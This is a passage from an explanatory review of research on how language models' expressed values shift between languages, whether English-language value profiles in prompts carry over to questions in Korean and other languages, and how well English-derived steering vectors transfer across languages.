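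These null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Sun and Wang could not repeat the same tests because Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their items. The first experiment is meant to measure social orientation, but its sample item asks how likely two people in a conflict are to get on better over time, which has little to do with putting the group first. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had found that a similar instruction made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones, so the instruction may have removed the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. When Sun and Wang repeated the circles test, only ERNIE, of the eight models, answered differently in the two languages. *Nature Human Behaviour* declined to publish their reply on the grounds that it did not fundamentally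 challenge the original conclusions.

The two older models therefore probably leaned towards the group in Chinese. It is still unknown whether current models do so on the same tests.

### Closer to the speakers' survey answers?

Comparing a model's answers with those of people who speak the language is a more direct way to look for cultural drift. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) did this in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, using 144 WVS questions and ten countries where the survey had used a single language. They tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, German, Russian, Vietnamese and Portuguese.

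The models gave a percentage for each answer option. Liu and colleagues compared these percentages with the national results using the Earth Mover's Distance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the average distance from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

When the prompt named no country, switching from English to Chinese raised the models' average alignment with China from 0.812 to 0.837. Switching to German raised their average alignment with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861, although GPT-5's fell very slightly. Across all countries, models and types of prompt, including some that named the country, using the local language raised alignment in more than 82% of 240 cases.

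These gains are small next to the differences between countries. In English, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, a gap about five times the size of the gains for China and Germany. The model was not especially close to China, even though DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

Liu and colleagues also compared the models with three waves of the survey, from 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022, on 75 questions shared by all three. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the latest wave. The comparison covered only countries that the models already matched fairly well, so the defaults may still be out of date for other countries.

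The evidence for cultural drift would be stronger with a comparison between mismatched languages and countries, such as a check on whether the models' Chinese answers also came closer than their English ones to German opinion. Opinion is divided in every country, so if the models simply spread their percentages more evenly in Chinese than in English, their answers would come closer to people's answers in almost every country. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and found that the alignment scores before and after correlated at 0.966 or more for every model. But adding 0.02 to every country's score would leave that correlation at 1, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a change of format as the cause of a 0.02 gain.

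Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, found a similar improvement with a different questionnaire, the 24 questions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede designed to place countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Four models from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek answered it 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese cut the total distance between the models and China by 15.2%.

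The models varied widely. GPT-4.1 came close to China when the questions were in Chinese, while GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States. GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States even in English, which is hard to reconcile with the independent leaning that Lu, Song and Zhang found in the same family of models. Luther and Brown also used unusually random sampling. They set the temperature, which controls how freely a model picks less probable words, to 2.

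*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* gives contrary evidence. It compares each model's answers to plain English questions with its answers when only the language is changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers moved by 0.105 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.128 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and 0.137 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 ended up 0.005 further from the people whom the WVS interviewed in that language, though it would have ended up 0.137 closer if all its movement had been towards them.

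Some of the shift between languages may be random variation in the models' answers. The study's 21,008 answers equal the product of four models, four types of prompt, 13 combinations of language and country, and 101 questions, so each model answered each version of a question once. Without repeats, the size of that random variation is unknown.

The three studies use different scales, but the results become comparable as percentage changes in the distance between a model's answers and people's:

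| Study | What the model gave | Comparison | Change in distance with matching language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a percentage for each option | China, average of eight models | −13% |
| Liu and colleagues | a percentage for each option | Germany, average of eight models | −13% |
| Luther and Brown | what the average person feels | China, total for six models | −15% |
| *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* | its own answer | speakers of each language, Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3% |
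| *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* | its own answer | speakers of each language, GPT-5.4 | +1% |
| *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* | its own answer | speakers of each language, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3% |
| *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting* | its own answer | speakers of each language, Qwen3-235B | +11% |

The form of the question probably explains part of this pattern. Luther and Brown changed "do you feel" to "does the average person feel" to keep the models from refusing, and a question in Chinese about the average person most naturally refers to someone in China. A request for percentages may have a similar effect. A model can answer with information about China even if it would give the same personal advice in both languages. The model's own answers matter more for the drift that an assigned profile has to overcome, and they hardly moved towards those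 of the language's speakers.

The studies also differ in their languages and models, so the form of the question isn't the only possible explanation. A single answer is a cruder measure than a set of percentages because it can't exactly match the views of a divided population.

### Does better language ability help?

A model may reflect the values of Danish speakers only once its Danish is good enough. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this idea in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, using English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Their models were three from Google's Gemma 2 series and three from OpenAI, up to GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier.

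They asked the models to imagine surveying random people on a topic, without naming a country, and had GPT-3.5 label each imagined reply as for or against. They measured alignment as the correlation, across topics, between the share of imagined replies in favour and the share in favour in the WVS and the European Values Study. The correlation is high when topics that get more support from a model's imagined Danes also get more support from real Danes.

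Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also had higher alignment in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English. There was no reliable relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models were less aligned. Each family had only three models, so these trends are tentative. But the results do rule out a simple rule that models with better Danish are more aligned with Danish values.

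The highest alignment scores were around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. Americans' answers would probably have predicted Danish opinion better than any of these models' answers in Danish.

Rystrøm and colleagues found that a model's consistency predicted its cultural alignment better than its language ability did. The models often gave contradictory answers when the prompt changed slightly. Random contradictions lower any correlation with survey data, so some of what looks like a lack of cultural alignment is noise.

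In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers that resembled American opinion more than local opinion. The same was true of three models in Danish and none in Portuguese.

### Religion, sex and marriage

An average over a hundred survey questions can hide large shifts on a few of them. The forum post *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a small test for such shifts in four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller "mini" version, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. The models scored topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society" in four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, with 20 samples for each topic and language.

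Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for religion, Islam and Christianity. The shifts were broadly similar across the models. They are in the direction one would expect from surveys of Arab countries, except perhaps for the higher scores for Christianity, which look more like a general shift in favour of religion.

In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores, although acceptance of it is much lower in mainland China than in most Western countries. If the models simply adopted the views of a language's speakers, their Chinese scores should have been low.

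Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed little between languages. Labat and colleagues likewise found uniform answers on gender equality across European languages. They found answers about homosexual couples nearly as uniform, but those answers evidently differ in Arabic.

Scores varied more between languages for the two larger models (an average standard deviation of 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6) than for the smaller ones (4.2 each). With so few models and topics, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly everything a score between 60 and 70, and in Hindi it refused to answer in all 20 samples. Low variation may therefore mean that a model avoids taking a position. The author warns that the translations are imperfect and that the results don't prove a model has a coherent set of values in each language.

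Scores for abstract topics don't directly measure the advice a model gives. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas in multiple languages, including Korean. Each dilemma, such as a choice between a career and one's parents' wishes, ended with "What should I do?" Two other language models scored how individualist the advice was, from 1 to 5.

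When only the language changed from English to another, all three models became less individualist, with a d of −0.75 for Gemini, −0.39 for Claude and −0.32 for GPT-5.4. But the English baseline has only ten answers per model. If those answers are independent, a d of up to about 0.65 could arise by chance, and only Gemini's shift exceeds that, by a small margin. When users also stated their country, using the local language instead of English made Claude slightly less individualist and Gemini slightly more so, by 0.14 points each, while GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. The direction of the shift can therefore depend on the model and on what else the prompt contains.

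Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with WVS averages, rescaled to the same five-point scale. Across all languages and prompts, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 1.85 for a woman's career after marriage and 1.78 for arranged marriage, but close to zero for a conflict between religion and career. On challenging a manager, the models were 0.26 points more deferential than survey respondents. These figures depend heavily on the rescaling, because a 4 for a piece of advice and a 4 on a question about divorce do not measure the same thing. The comparison between languages avoids this problem because it compares pieces of advice on the same dilemma.

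### Reconciling the results

Several of these findings are compatible once we account for the choice of topic. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting*, for example, 10 of the 101 questions concern religion and science. Suppose a model's answers to those ten came 0.1 closer to Arabic speakers' views, and its other 91 answers moved at random. The average over all questions would improve by only 0.01, about as much as Gemini's did. The survey result and the Arabic scores from the forum test could then both be right. Answers on different topics can also move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average.

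A model can move towards a culture and still not get very close to it, because language only slightly changes the general lean of its answers. In Luther and Brown's totals, the models' answers to English questions were on average 18 points from the United States and 37 from China on each of Hofstede's dimensions, which run roughly from 0 to 100. With Chinese questions, the distances were 24 and 32. The answers moved away from the United States and towards China but stayed closer to the United States. Lu, Song and Zhang measured the movement between languages, whereas Rystrøm and colleagues mostly measured how close the answers came to a population, so a model can show a clear effect on one measure and a poor result on the other.

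Many languages are also spoken in more than one country. Without further information, a model gives the same answer to a question in Spanish whether it comes from Argentina, Chile or Uruguay, the three Spanish-speaking countries that Liu and colleagues used. Chinese is also the main language of Taiwan, where same-sex marriage is legal. Taiwanese writing may have contributed to the high scores for homosexuality in Chinese, though nobody has traced the source of those scores.

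But shared languages can't explain everything. Some models leaned towards American opinion in Danish and Dutch, which point to a single country much more clearly than Portuguese does. Japanese is tied to one country even more clearly, yet Jeripity Venkata found that the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than Japanese survey answers suggest. He suspects that the training data contain an old-fashioned picture of Japan. If so, the models' answers drift towards what people have written rather than what speakers now believe, as with the influence of state media on answers about China.

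Some apparent drift comes from translation. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* compares how seven models rate humans and AI on various qualities in English and Chinese. The ratings for emotional perceptiveness differed strongly between the languages, but the Chinese phrase means considerate of others rather than sensitive to emotions, so the models were partly rating a different quality. The ratings for intrinsic worth, which was translated accurately, also differed, but by less.

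The language a model reasons in also matters. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varies the reasoning language and the question's language separately in a test of moral judgments in English and Chinese. Changing the reasoning language shifted the judgments about twice as much as changing the question's language. A model that reasons in English about a Korean question and then answers in Korean may therefore stay closer to its English defaults than if it had reasoned in Korean.

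For the user with the family business, the model's default in Korean is therefore hard to predict. The average Korean answer in the WVS is a poor guide, and so is a model's drift on another topic or in another Asian language. The profile might have to counteract a strong tendency to favour family duty, or almost none.

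## Does a profile written in the prompt hold when the question comes in another language?

A developer can write a profile into the system prompt, which comes before the conversation and applies to all of it, or a user can state it in a first message. Either way, the profile is just part of the preceding text from which the model predicts each word of its answer. In the family-business example, the English sentence about making one's own choices and the Korean question about parents and their firm make different answers more probable.

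A profile holds only if the model identifies the right priorities in the English text, keeps applying them through a long conversation in Korean, and gives them more weight than the default values that a Korean question brings out. A tester can check each condition. If the model can't restate the profile correctly in Korean, it has misinterpreted the text. If its first Korean answer follows the profile but its twentieth does not, the profile's influence has faded. If it restates the profile correctly but its first answer still recommends staying at the firm, the defaults are probably stronger than the instruction, and a better translation may not help.

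### The grid of profile and query languages

Two languages give four combinations of profile and question. Here are invented gains in self-direction for each:

| | English question | Korean question |
|---|---|---|
| English profile | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Korean profile | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The English profile has a retention of 75% in Korean. In this example, the gain depends on whether the profile and the question are in the same language. It averages 1.15 when they are and 0.85 when they aren't, so translating the profile into Korean would recover most of the loss. The model is no harder to influence in Korean, since the average gain is 1.0 for questions in either language, but the top row alone doesn't show this. If the Korean profile had also produced a gain of 0.9 on Korean questions, translating it would have achieved nothing. Only a test of the mixed combinations can distinguish these cases.

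Most studies don't test an instruction in one language with a question in another. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* both write the instruction in the language of the question. Luther and Brown have English and Chinese versions of system prompts that name the United States or China. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* tests each country's role in the country's main language, in English and in Chinese. This separates language from country, but the instruction and the question are still in the same language.

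Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, combine English system prompts with questions in other languages, but they mainly measure how accurate the answers are. Asseri and Asseri's experiment includes prompts that describe a respondent's nationality in English and ask the question in Arabic, and prompts that do the reverse.

| Profile in | Question in | What these studies tested |
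|---|---|---|
| English | English | value profiles, personality profiles, cultural framing |
| another language | the same language | cultural framing, general system prompts |
| English | another language | general system prompts, nationality (Arabic questions) |
| another language | English | nationality (Arabic descriptions) |
| another language | a third language | nothing |

So we have only indirect evidence about the combination in the family-business example, a value profile in English and a question in Korean. Most of that evidence concerns cultural framing.

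### Naming a country in 11 languages

Some early work on cultural framing used only English. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that naming a country made models reproduce real cultural differences, but listed its English prompts among the reasons for caution.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté took the method to 11 languages and paired each with one country, for instance Arabic with Egypt and Hindi with India. The preprint, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), gives the results in detail. The ten models are now dated and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 63 questions, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the WVS. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked every question in four versions:

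- in the local language, with no perspective
- in the local language, "from the perspective of a human"
- in the local language, from the perspective of, say, a Chinese person
- in English, from the perspective of, say, a Chinese person

They ran each version up to 12 times per model and country, and collected 332,640 responses. They then left the first version out of most of the analysis, because the models kept switching between answering as a person and answering as an AI. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. A prompt that assigns a value profile should therefore specify whose values the model is to apply.

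Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the models with people in two ways. For each question, they calculated the correlation across countries, which is high if the model's answers rise and fall from country to country as people's do. For each country, they also calculated the correlation across 23 WVS questions, which is high if the model ranks the issues as people there do. These are the averages over the ten models:

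| Correlation with people's answers | Local language, "a human" | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across countries, Hofstede's six dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Across countries, WVS questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across questions, for the country in question | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming the country improved the match more than using its language did. Doing both worked less well than naming the country in English on the first two measures and about as well on the third.

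On the WVS questions, switching the language alone made the answers vary between countries almost as much as naming the country in English did (a coefficient of variation of 0.16, compared with 0.18). But most of the variation from language had little to do with how people in those countries differ. That makes it more worrying for someone using an assigned profile, because nobody could predict it from what is known about the speakers.

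Countries also varied around this average. When the prompt named the country, using the local language raised the correlation by 0.13 for India, 0.11 for Turkey and 0.10 for China, and lowered it by 0.07 for both Egypt and Russia. For the United States, the local language is English, so the two prompts naming the country were identical, and their correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. The differences for India and Egypt are therefore probably more than variation between runs, though this comparison doesn't measure the effects of translation.

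### How much of the framing carries over

The published averages also allow an estimate of retention, with English as the source language. The score measures Hofstede's individualism, the extent to which people's own choices determine their place in society. When the prompt named no country, the models scored 0.30 in English, on a scale whose midpoint is 0. Asking in English for a Chinese person's perspective lowered the score to −0.03, a change of −0.33. The same request in Chinese lowered it from 0.19 to 0.06, a change of −0.13. Retention, the change in Chinese divided by the change in English, was therefore 39%.

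| Perspective | Gain in English | Gain in the local language | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | −0.27 | −0.19 | 70% |
| Arab | −0.26 | −0.15 | 58% |
| Russian | −0.26 | −0.14 | 54% |
| Chinese | −0.33 | −0.13 | 39% |
| Japanese | −0.31 | −0.10 | 32% |

Across the nine countries where framing noticeably lowered the English score, the average gain in the local language was about half the gain in English. The two runs of the American prompt differed by only 0.02, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference between languages. Translation might explain some of it, because the individualism score is based on just four questions.

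The Chinese answers gained half as much as the English ones, but they started lower, so the resulting levels were only 0.09 apart. The WVS correlations show the same pattern for Egypt. An Arab perspective raised the correlation with Egyptians from 0.09 to 0.48 in English, but only from 0.26 to 0.41 in Arabic. The Arabic answers apparently already contained part of what the framing supplied in English, which would explain why combining Arabic with the framing achieves no more than framing in English.

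This overlap applies only to framings that match the language. A user who wants more independence than is usual in Korean writing is asking the model to move away from the Korean defaults, whatever they may be, so the language would work against the instruction. This experiment does not test such mismatches, for example a Dutch perspective in Hindi.

The models also differed greatly. On individualism, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers correlated with the real differences between countries at 0.89 when the framing was in English and 0.87 when it was in the local languages. For Mistral Large, the correlation fell from 0.74 in English to −0.07 in the local languages. With only 11 countries, correlations below about 0.6 can easily arise by chance, so small differences between models mean little. But a gap as large as Mistral's suggests that developers shouldn't infer how one model handles a framing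 in Hindi or Turkish from how another does.

### The countries that models return to

All ten models matched people in Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan much better than people in the other seven countries. When only the language varied, the average correlations with these four countries ranged from 0.68 to 0.75, and the next highest was 0.35, with Brazil. Japanese people's answers to these questions resemble those of the other three populations, which makes Japan's place in this group less surprising. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen showed the same pattern as the American ones.

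Framing questions from a country's perspective often failed to overcome this tendency. When the models answered in English from an Indian perspective, their answers correlated at 0.20 with Indians' answers and at 0.72 with Americans'. The correlation with Indians' answers was slightly higher, at 0.25, when the questions were asked in Hindi without naming India.

An instruction can have a strong effect and still produce the wrong profile. Instructing the models in English to answer from an Arab perspective changed their usual answers the most, but the new answers correlated less with those of Egyptians (0.48) than with those of Turks (0.62) or Iranians (0.67). The comparison is not quite fair, since the survey left out four of the 23 questions in Egypt and two in Iran.

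The models' answers to some questions hardly changed. For example, people in different countries disagree strongly about whether homosexuality is justifiable, but the models rated it as highly justifiable in most versions. Such answers might look stable across languages whatever profile the prompt assigned.

### Four ways to mention a country

The wording of a framing also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares four versions of its 101 WVS questions in newer models. The first changes only the language. The other three add, in the language of the question, a statement that the user is from a country ("I am from Egypt"), an instruction to answer as if the model were from there, or an instruction to predict how someone from there would answer. The table gives the change in distance from the survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to the same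 model's answers to plain English questions. Positive numbers mean that the answers came closer.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona's country | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The models could evidently use what they had learned about a country, but three of the four used it much more when asked for a prediction than when told where the user lives. That is often reasonable, because someone who mentions being from Egypt has not asked for a typical Egyptian opinion. But users who state their own values usually want the advice to reflect them, so a stated profile won't necessarily have as weak an effect as the user's country did.

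Even in the best version, most of the movement did not bring the model's answers closer to people's. GPT-5.4's predictions moved 0.261 from its plain English answers but came only 0.073 closer to people's, 28% of the largest gain possible from that much movement. With only the user's country, the share was 4%. Asking Claude for a prediction, rather than only telling it the user's country, increased the movement from 0.150 to 0.209 but brought its answers almost no closer to the survey.

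Two features of the set-up make the comparison less precise. Every prompt ended with an instruction to choose the option closest to "your view" if the model was unsure. This conflicted with the prompts that asked the model to predict someone else's answer, and may have weakened the effect. Gemini also gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions and refused most often in Arabic, so its figures partly depend on which questions it answered.

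Several of the 13 combinations of language and country share a language, which helps to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the country it names. When Arabic prompts name Egypt, Jordan or Morocco, any systematic difference between the answers must come from the country named. For three of the four models, predictions improved more for Jordan than for any other country.

The influence of the country is even clearer in English, because the plain answers and the predictions are both in that language. Predictions for Kenya were consistently among those that improved most. GPT-5.4's predictions improved by only 0.025 for the United States and 0.010 for Britain, because its plain English answers were already fairly close to the survey for these two countries. Qwen's predictions for both ended up further from the survey than its plain answers.

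The improvement was concentrated in a few subjects. GPT-5.4's predictions came 0.187 closer to people's answers on religion and science, 0.111 on work and economic fairness, and 0.076 on morality. It did less well on trust in institutions. For example, it greatly overestimated trust in India and underestimated it in China. The models seem to reproduce the best-known differences between countries but few of the others.

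Models built for a particular language did not do better. Airavata, a Hindi model, improved by 0.031 when predicting Indian answers, compared with 0.093 for GPT-5.4. The answers from Jais, an Arabic model, moved slightly away from those of the Arabic-speaking populations it was supposed to predict. These results suggest that an instruction still needs to be tested even when the model was built for the language. They don't show that specialising in a language is useless, because both models are much smaller than the leading general ones.

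### A country label is a coarse stand-in for a value profile

None of these framings is a value profile, because a country's name stands for millions of people who disagree with one another, and a model has to infer which of their values the user means. The user in the family-business example chose two priorities. "Answer as a Korean person" would add views on religion, politics and sex that the user never mentioned, and it would probably misrepresent the two priorities they chose.

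The model may also caricature a country. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked about an ideal job from a Dutch perspective, Gemini described organising bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories. Llama began several Russian answers with "Comrade".

That picture can also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared 40 countries' WVS results since about 1999 with the answers of four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models placed most countries near their latest survey results, but typically several years behind. They also understated how much values had changed and rarely reproduced a change of direction. Two people who name the same country may therefore both get advice based on values that are no longer common there.

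A written profile avoids these problems because it states the priorities directly, and a tester can check the answers against the profile instead of a national average. But a profile uses words such as "tradition", which, unlike a country's name, don't have a nearly exact translation in every language. We therefore can't assume that the retention of about one half for individualism applies to value profiles. Retention could be higher, because the model needn't rely on a stereotype, or lower, because the instruction is more abstract.

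Personality profiles are a closer comparison. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on English dialogues in which the prompt specified one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Specifying a trait usually raised its score relative to a prompt with no personality. The increase was clear for openness and neuroticism and less pronounced for conscientiousness and agreeableness. One possible reason is that chat models are already conscientious and agreeable without being asked, which would leave less room for an increase.

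Even within English, then, the same kind of instruction affects each trait differently. If values behave similarly, an average over a whole profile could hide a failure in Korean, where self-direction might keep its entire gain while tradition loses most of its own.

### Translate the profile or keep it in English?

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this choice. They assembled 1,000 system prompts from pieces such as roles, emotions, scenarios and requests to reason step by step, and tested them on three small models. The questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgment in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They kept the system prompt in English in some tests and translated it into the language of the question in others.

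English prompts did slightly worse. Accuracy was lower and varied more between languages, and the models gave the same answer in all five languages less often. Zhang and colleagues call the loss marginal and see practical advantages in keeping one English prompt.

The study's prompts did not assign values, and most of its questions have a correct answer. A model can solve an equation correctly while ignoring part of its system prompt, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee that adherence to an assigned profile would also drop only slightly. The study does show that these models could generally work with an English instruction and a question in another language.

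If the profile stays in English, the same text is used for every language and no translator can change its meaning. Translating it into Korean puts the instruction and the question in the same language, but a poorly chosen word for "tradition" would change the profile. Anyone who relies on a Korean version should have a second translator translate it back into English and compare the result with the original.

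A developer could also include both versions and state that the English one takes precedence if they conflict. None of the studies above tested this. Adding the combined prompt as one more condition and comparing it with each version alone would show whether the Korean text adds anything.

### Naming, defining and illustrating the values

A list of value names leaves much open to interpretation. Zhang and colleagues found that naming good qualities in a prompt, as in "You are smart and reliable", had no significant effect on accuracy or consistency. Naming a value, as in "You are independent", might have just as little effect. Prompts with scenarios or requests to reason step by step were associated with higher accuracy and more consistent answers across languages.

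Instructions about role, behaviour and style, the parts of a prompt that most resemble a value profile, were associated with lower accuracy and consistency. The models sometimes followed the requested style at the expense of the task. But this result may exaggerate the risk, because Zhang and colleagues scored every answer against a fixed correct one. They would have counted a changed moral judgment as an error even if the role was meant to change it.

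In the family business case, a definition could state that self-direction means making one's own decisions about work and family, and that it takes priority even when parents disagree. Stating the priority matters because the original profile did not specify conformity. An example can show the priority in practice, such as a user who turns down a relative's job offer and wants help explaining the decision politely. The example should not involve a family firm, or the test would only show that the model can copy it.

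The same problem arises with the PVQ. Its portraits would make good definitions in any language, but a model with them in its prompt could score well on the questionnaire just by repeating them, so the tester would need other questions.

The optimised prompts that worked best for cultural framing in Khan and colleagues' experiment included examples, which is some evidence that examples help. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the examples.

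How an instruction is phrased may matter as much as what it says. Models made more use of a country when asked for a prediction than when a user only mentioned it, so a profile may work better as a task ("Recommend what best serves someone who puts their own choices before tradition") than as a remark ("I value independence"). A developer can make this change in one English sentence.

Telling the model which language to think in looks less promising. Zhang and colleagues found that instructions about which language to use lowered accuracy and consistency, often because switching languages distorted the meaning. The language a model reasons in can affect its judgments more than the language of the question does, so always reasoning in English might still preserve a profile better, but the model's advice could lose details of the Korean question.

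Developers can also search for a good wording automatically. Zhang and colleagues used a program to alter and select system prompts over 25 rounds, judging them by accuracy and consistency in all five languages together. The resulting prompts improved every measure by 5–10%. The same procedure could select the wording of a value profile by its retention, provided the final test uses different questions from the search.

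## Do steering vectors taken from one language work in another?

Researchers compute a steering vector from text in a particular language, and it may work less well in others. The vector is a list of numbers that stays the same whatever language the user writes in, whereas a translator can distort a written profile and the model can misread it. The evidence on whether vectors work across languages is more direct than the evidence on prompts. In two studies, researchers steer models towards named values and then test them in several languages, though they strengthen one value at a time and never assign a complete profile.

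### Subtracting one average from another

Han and colleagues use a common method called difference in means. They had a model answer 26,334 messages that touch on Schwartz's ten values, each the opening message of a real chatbot conversation. For each value, GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into those that expressed it and those that didn't. One user asked how to earn a higher salary, and an answer about gaining qualifications and seeking promotion counted as expressing achievement. Another asked how to stop measuring self-worth by productivity, and an answer that recommended rest and self-compassion did not.

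In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the study, the activations at each layer are a list of 3,584 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Han and colleagues average the lists over all the tokens of an answer, then over all the answers in each group, and subtract:

v = (average for answers that express the value) − (average for answers that do not)

The result, v, is the steering vector. To use it, they add it to the activations a at one layer, for every token of a new conversation:

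a′ = a + α × v

α sets the steering strength. Answers also differ in subject, length and tone, but these differences average out if both groups contain the same mixture.

A direction that is good for recognising a value isn't necessarily good for steering a model towards it. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same activations. It sorted the answers very accurately, but steering along its direction raised Qwen's PVQ scores by only 1.87 points, compared with 2.84 for the difference in means.

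The language of the answers also affects the activations, but subtracting one average from the other can cancel this effect. In a simplified example, each activation has two numbers. The first depends on the language and the second on how strongly the text expresses self-direction. English answers that express self-direction average (10, 5), and English answers that don't average (10, 2). The steering vector is the difference, (0, 3). Adding it to a Korean activation of (−4, 2) gives (−4, 5), which raises the self-direction number and leaves the language number unchanged.

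This only works if language shifts the activations by a roughly fixed amount. Kirtane and Huang (2026) found some support for that in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*. They took the difference in activations between the same texts in two languages, which cancelled the content and left a "language vector". They then gave models worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language, and added the vector to the activations for the examples. On mathematics problems in 12 languages, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 61.0% to 65.9%. Random vectors of the same length raised it only to 62.4%. The tasks were mathematics and logical inference, so the result is evidence about how models represent language, not about values.

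The cancellation can fail if the two groups contain different mixtures of languages. In the example, suppose 40% of the answers that express self-direction are in Korean, but only 10% of the other answers are. The difference becomes (−4.2, 3), and the vector now pushes English answers towards Korean. Researchers can prevent this by using the same single language, or the same mixture of languages, in both groups.

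A harder problem is that expressing a value in English may involve something specific to English, such as stock phrases about following your own path. Call the general part of the value v and the English part w(en). The subtraction then gives a steering vector of v + w(en), but a Korean answer needs v + w(ko). More English data can't remove w(en), because every English answer that expresses the value contains it.

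Even a vector that contains nothing specific to English might not work equally well in every language. Later layers turn the changed activations into words, and they may respond more weakly to the same change in Korean than in English.

### English vectors in five languages

Han and colleagues made two vectors for each value. For the intrinsic vector, the model answered without a system prompt, so any value in its answers came from its defaults. For the prompted vector, the model answered with a system prompt instructing it to prioritise the value, in one of 500 wordings. The other steps were the same. Either vector can later steer the model without such a prompt.

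They took both kinds of vector from English text and tested them on the PVQ in five languages. These are the gains for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the six-point scale, averaged over the ten values:

| Query language | Gain, prompted | Retention | Gain, intrinsic | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.44 | source | 1.86 | source |
| Chinese | 1.49 | 61% | 1.37 | 74% |
| Spanish | 2.71 | 111% | 2.13 | 115% |
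| French | 2.46 | 101% | 2.05 | 110% |
| Korean | 1.95 | 80% | 1.29 | 69% |

The English vectors keep their full effect in Spanish and French but lose between a fifth and two fifths of it in Chinese and Korean. A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the loss in Chinese, since Qwen comes from a Chinese company. Vocabulary and script may matter more, since Spanish and French are much closer to English in both. Nobody made a vector from Korean text for comparison, so the loss in Korean could come from using an English vector, or the model could be harder to steer in Korean with any vector.

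Han and colleagues also had the model answer the PVQ in its own words, and GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer expressed the value.

| Query language | Gain, prompted | Retention | Gain, intrinsic | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 | source | 1.03 | source |
| Chinese | 0.80 | 71% | 0.85 | 83% |
| Spanish | 1.23 | 110% | 1.01 | 98% |
| French | 1.27 | 113% | 1.06 | 103% |
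| Korean | 0.78 | 70% | 0.93 | 90% |

Retention is similar to before, but the gains are much smaller relative to the length of the scale. In English, the prompted vectors moved questionnaire ratings by 49% of the range of the 1-to-6 scale, but moved scores for written answers by only 11% of the range of the 0-to-10 scale. The questionnaire results therefore probably overstate the change someone asking for advice would notice.

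Part of the questionnaire gain may reflect instruction-following rather than values. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The researchers interpret what the differences share as a general tendency to follow instructions, added to the value itself.

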